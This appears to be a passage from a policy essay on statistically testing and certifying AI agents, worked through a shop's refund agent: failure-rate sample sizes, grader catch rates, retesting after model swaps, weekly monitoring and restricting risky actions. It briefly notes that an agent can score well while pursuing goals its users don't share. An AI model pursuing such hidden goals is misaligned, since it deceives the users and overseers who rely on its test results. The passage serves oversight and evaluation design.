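A run of 300 accepted requests without a failure would also show that the rate is below 1%, and would cost only $1,500. But an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass that test only 22% of the time. It would pass the longer test about 72% of the time, while an agent right at the 1% limit would pass it only about 4% of the time. The longer test costs $8,000, but the shop would have spent much of that anyway if staff were already checking every decision.

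The separate threshold for each language stops good results in English from hiding bad ones in Welsh. If a language has too few requests for the test, staff keep checking every request in that language.

The test also depends on how many errors the graders catch. To measure this, the shop should plant some errors among the 1,600 decisions and leave them out of the failure count. If the graders catch only 80% of the planted errors, they have probably missed a fifth of the real ones too, and the permitted number of failures should fall from 9 to 6.

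Pan and colleagues say the operator should document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest any affected parts. That works for a new payment tool with a limited role. But when the supplier replaces the language model, nobody can say which parts are unaffected, so the operator must run the full test to meet the refund requirement.

The weekly checks are meant to catch changes that nobody announced, such as a new kind of fraud. If staff find nine or more failures in 400 checks over four weeks, the shop goes back to reviewing everything. The chance of that happening within four weeks would be about 85% if the failure rate rose to 3%, and about 2% if it stayed at 1%.

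None of this covers the worst things the agent could do, such as revealing another customer's records. If one such disclosure cost $50,000, the limit would be 0.01% and the shop would need 30,000 clean cases. The shop would do better to restrict the agent. The software can give the agent only the records of a customer who has passed the identity check, and send refunds only to the card that paid for the order. Staff can test both restrictions directly.

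A published benchmark could not replace the shop's own test, because even an agent that never failed one of τ-bench's 26 clean airline tasks could have a true failure rate of up to about 11%.

### Gaming, false security and cost

A company under pressure to pass will look for easier ways to do so than improving its system. It might define failure narrowly, draw its sample from a quiet month or leave out difficult requests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* warns that developers could raise their reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults.

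Several rules would make a standard harder to game. Someone outside the company could draw the sample, and the company could publish its definition of failure before the test. Reporting the share of requests accepted would reveal an assessor that accepts only trivial ones. Researchers also recommend benchmarks that generate new tasks and vary the format of the data, so that agents can't succeed by looking up the answers online. Some gaming would still occur, but without a standard, a company can publish whichever score looks best.

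The objection that scores create false security is harder to answer. As the same paper acknowledges, an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its users don't share, so good scores are necessary but not sufficient. Similarly, a calculated failure probability below one in a billion does not satisfy the FAA's rule if experience shows that the failure can happen.

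A certificate can help by listing the conduct and conditions the test didn't cover, and by expiring when the system changes. But it can't stop staff from becoming less vigilant once the system is certified. The weekly checks matter more than the initial test because they keep producing evidence after that happens.

Cost is a fair objection to testing in some cases. A shop with 200 refund requests a year has no reason to run the test, because collecting even 300 cases would take 18 months and staff can review every request for $1,000 a year. Larger firms can spread the cost over many cases, and a supplier could test the parts that all its customers share. Testing becomes prohibitively expensive when failures are very harmful and very rare. But a firm that can't afford to show that such failures are rare enough hasn't shown that the system can safely work alone, so it should keep human review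 or restrict what the system can do.

### One threshold or common reporting

Customers could understand a single threshold for all AI systems, inspectors could apply it anywhere, and companies could not lobby each industry's regulator for a softer one. But it would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others, as a single error limit for drones would be. A threshold set for a $50,000 loss would require every shop to collect 30,000 clean cases, and one set for a $500 loss would permit very expensive failures elsewhere.

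It would be better to require a common reporting format and let each sector set its own thresholds. Every supplier would fill in the same rows as in the refund agent's table. This would settle, or at least disclose, most of the choices that researchers now make differently. Suppliers would also report how much work the system had done. Pan and colleagues propose registries that publish the number of systems in use and their task-hours or tool calls, so that readers can calculate incident rates from incident counts.

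Industrial safety already has a similar arrangement. IEC 61508 is a general standard, and separate standards adapt it to machinery, chemical processing and nuclear power. The IEC defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, so the general standard doesn't have to set a single level for everyone.

A standard gives inspectors something to measure against. English law requires operators to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and Ladkin (2008) reports that the British Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to judge whether they have. Taddeo and colleagues proposed nearly the same principle for defence AI, but it gives inspectors no figure to measure against because defence AI has no such standard.

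Setting thresholds by sector works less well for general-purpose assistants, because the same assistant might pay an invoice and book a hospital appointment. Thresholds for such a system should apply to each kind of action rather than to the product, so that its payments meet the limit for payments and its hospital bookings meet the limit for health care. The supplier would then have to report each kind of action separately, so an assistant that does more things would need more testing.

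One rule could apply to every sector without a numerical threshold. Aviation rules prohibit designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability. The equivalent for AI would prohibit a system from taking an action alone if one mistake could cause a catastrophe and no other safeguard would prevent it. An inspector could check this from the design, before any testing.
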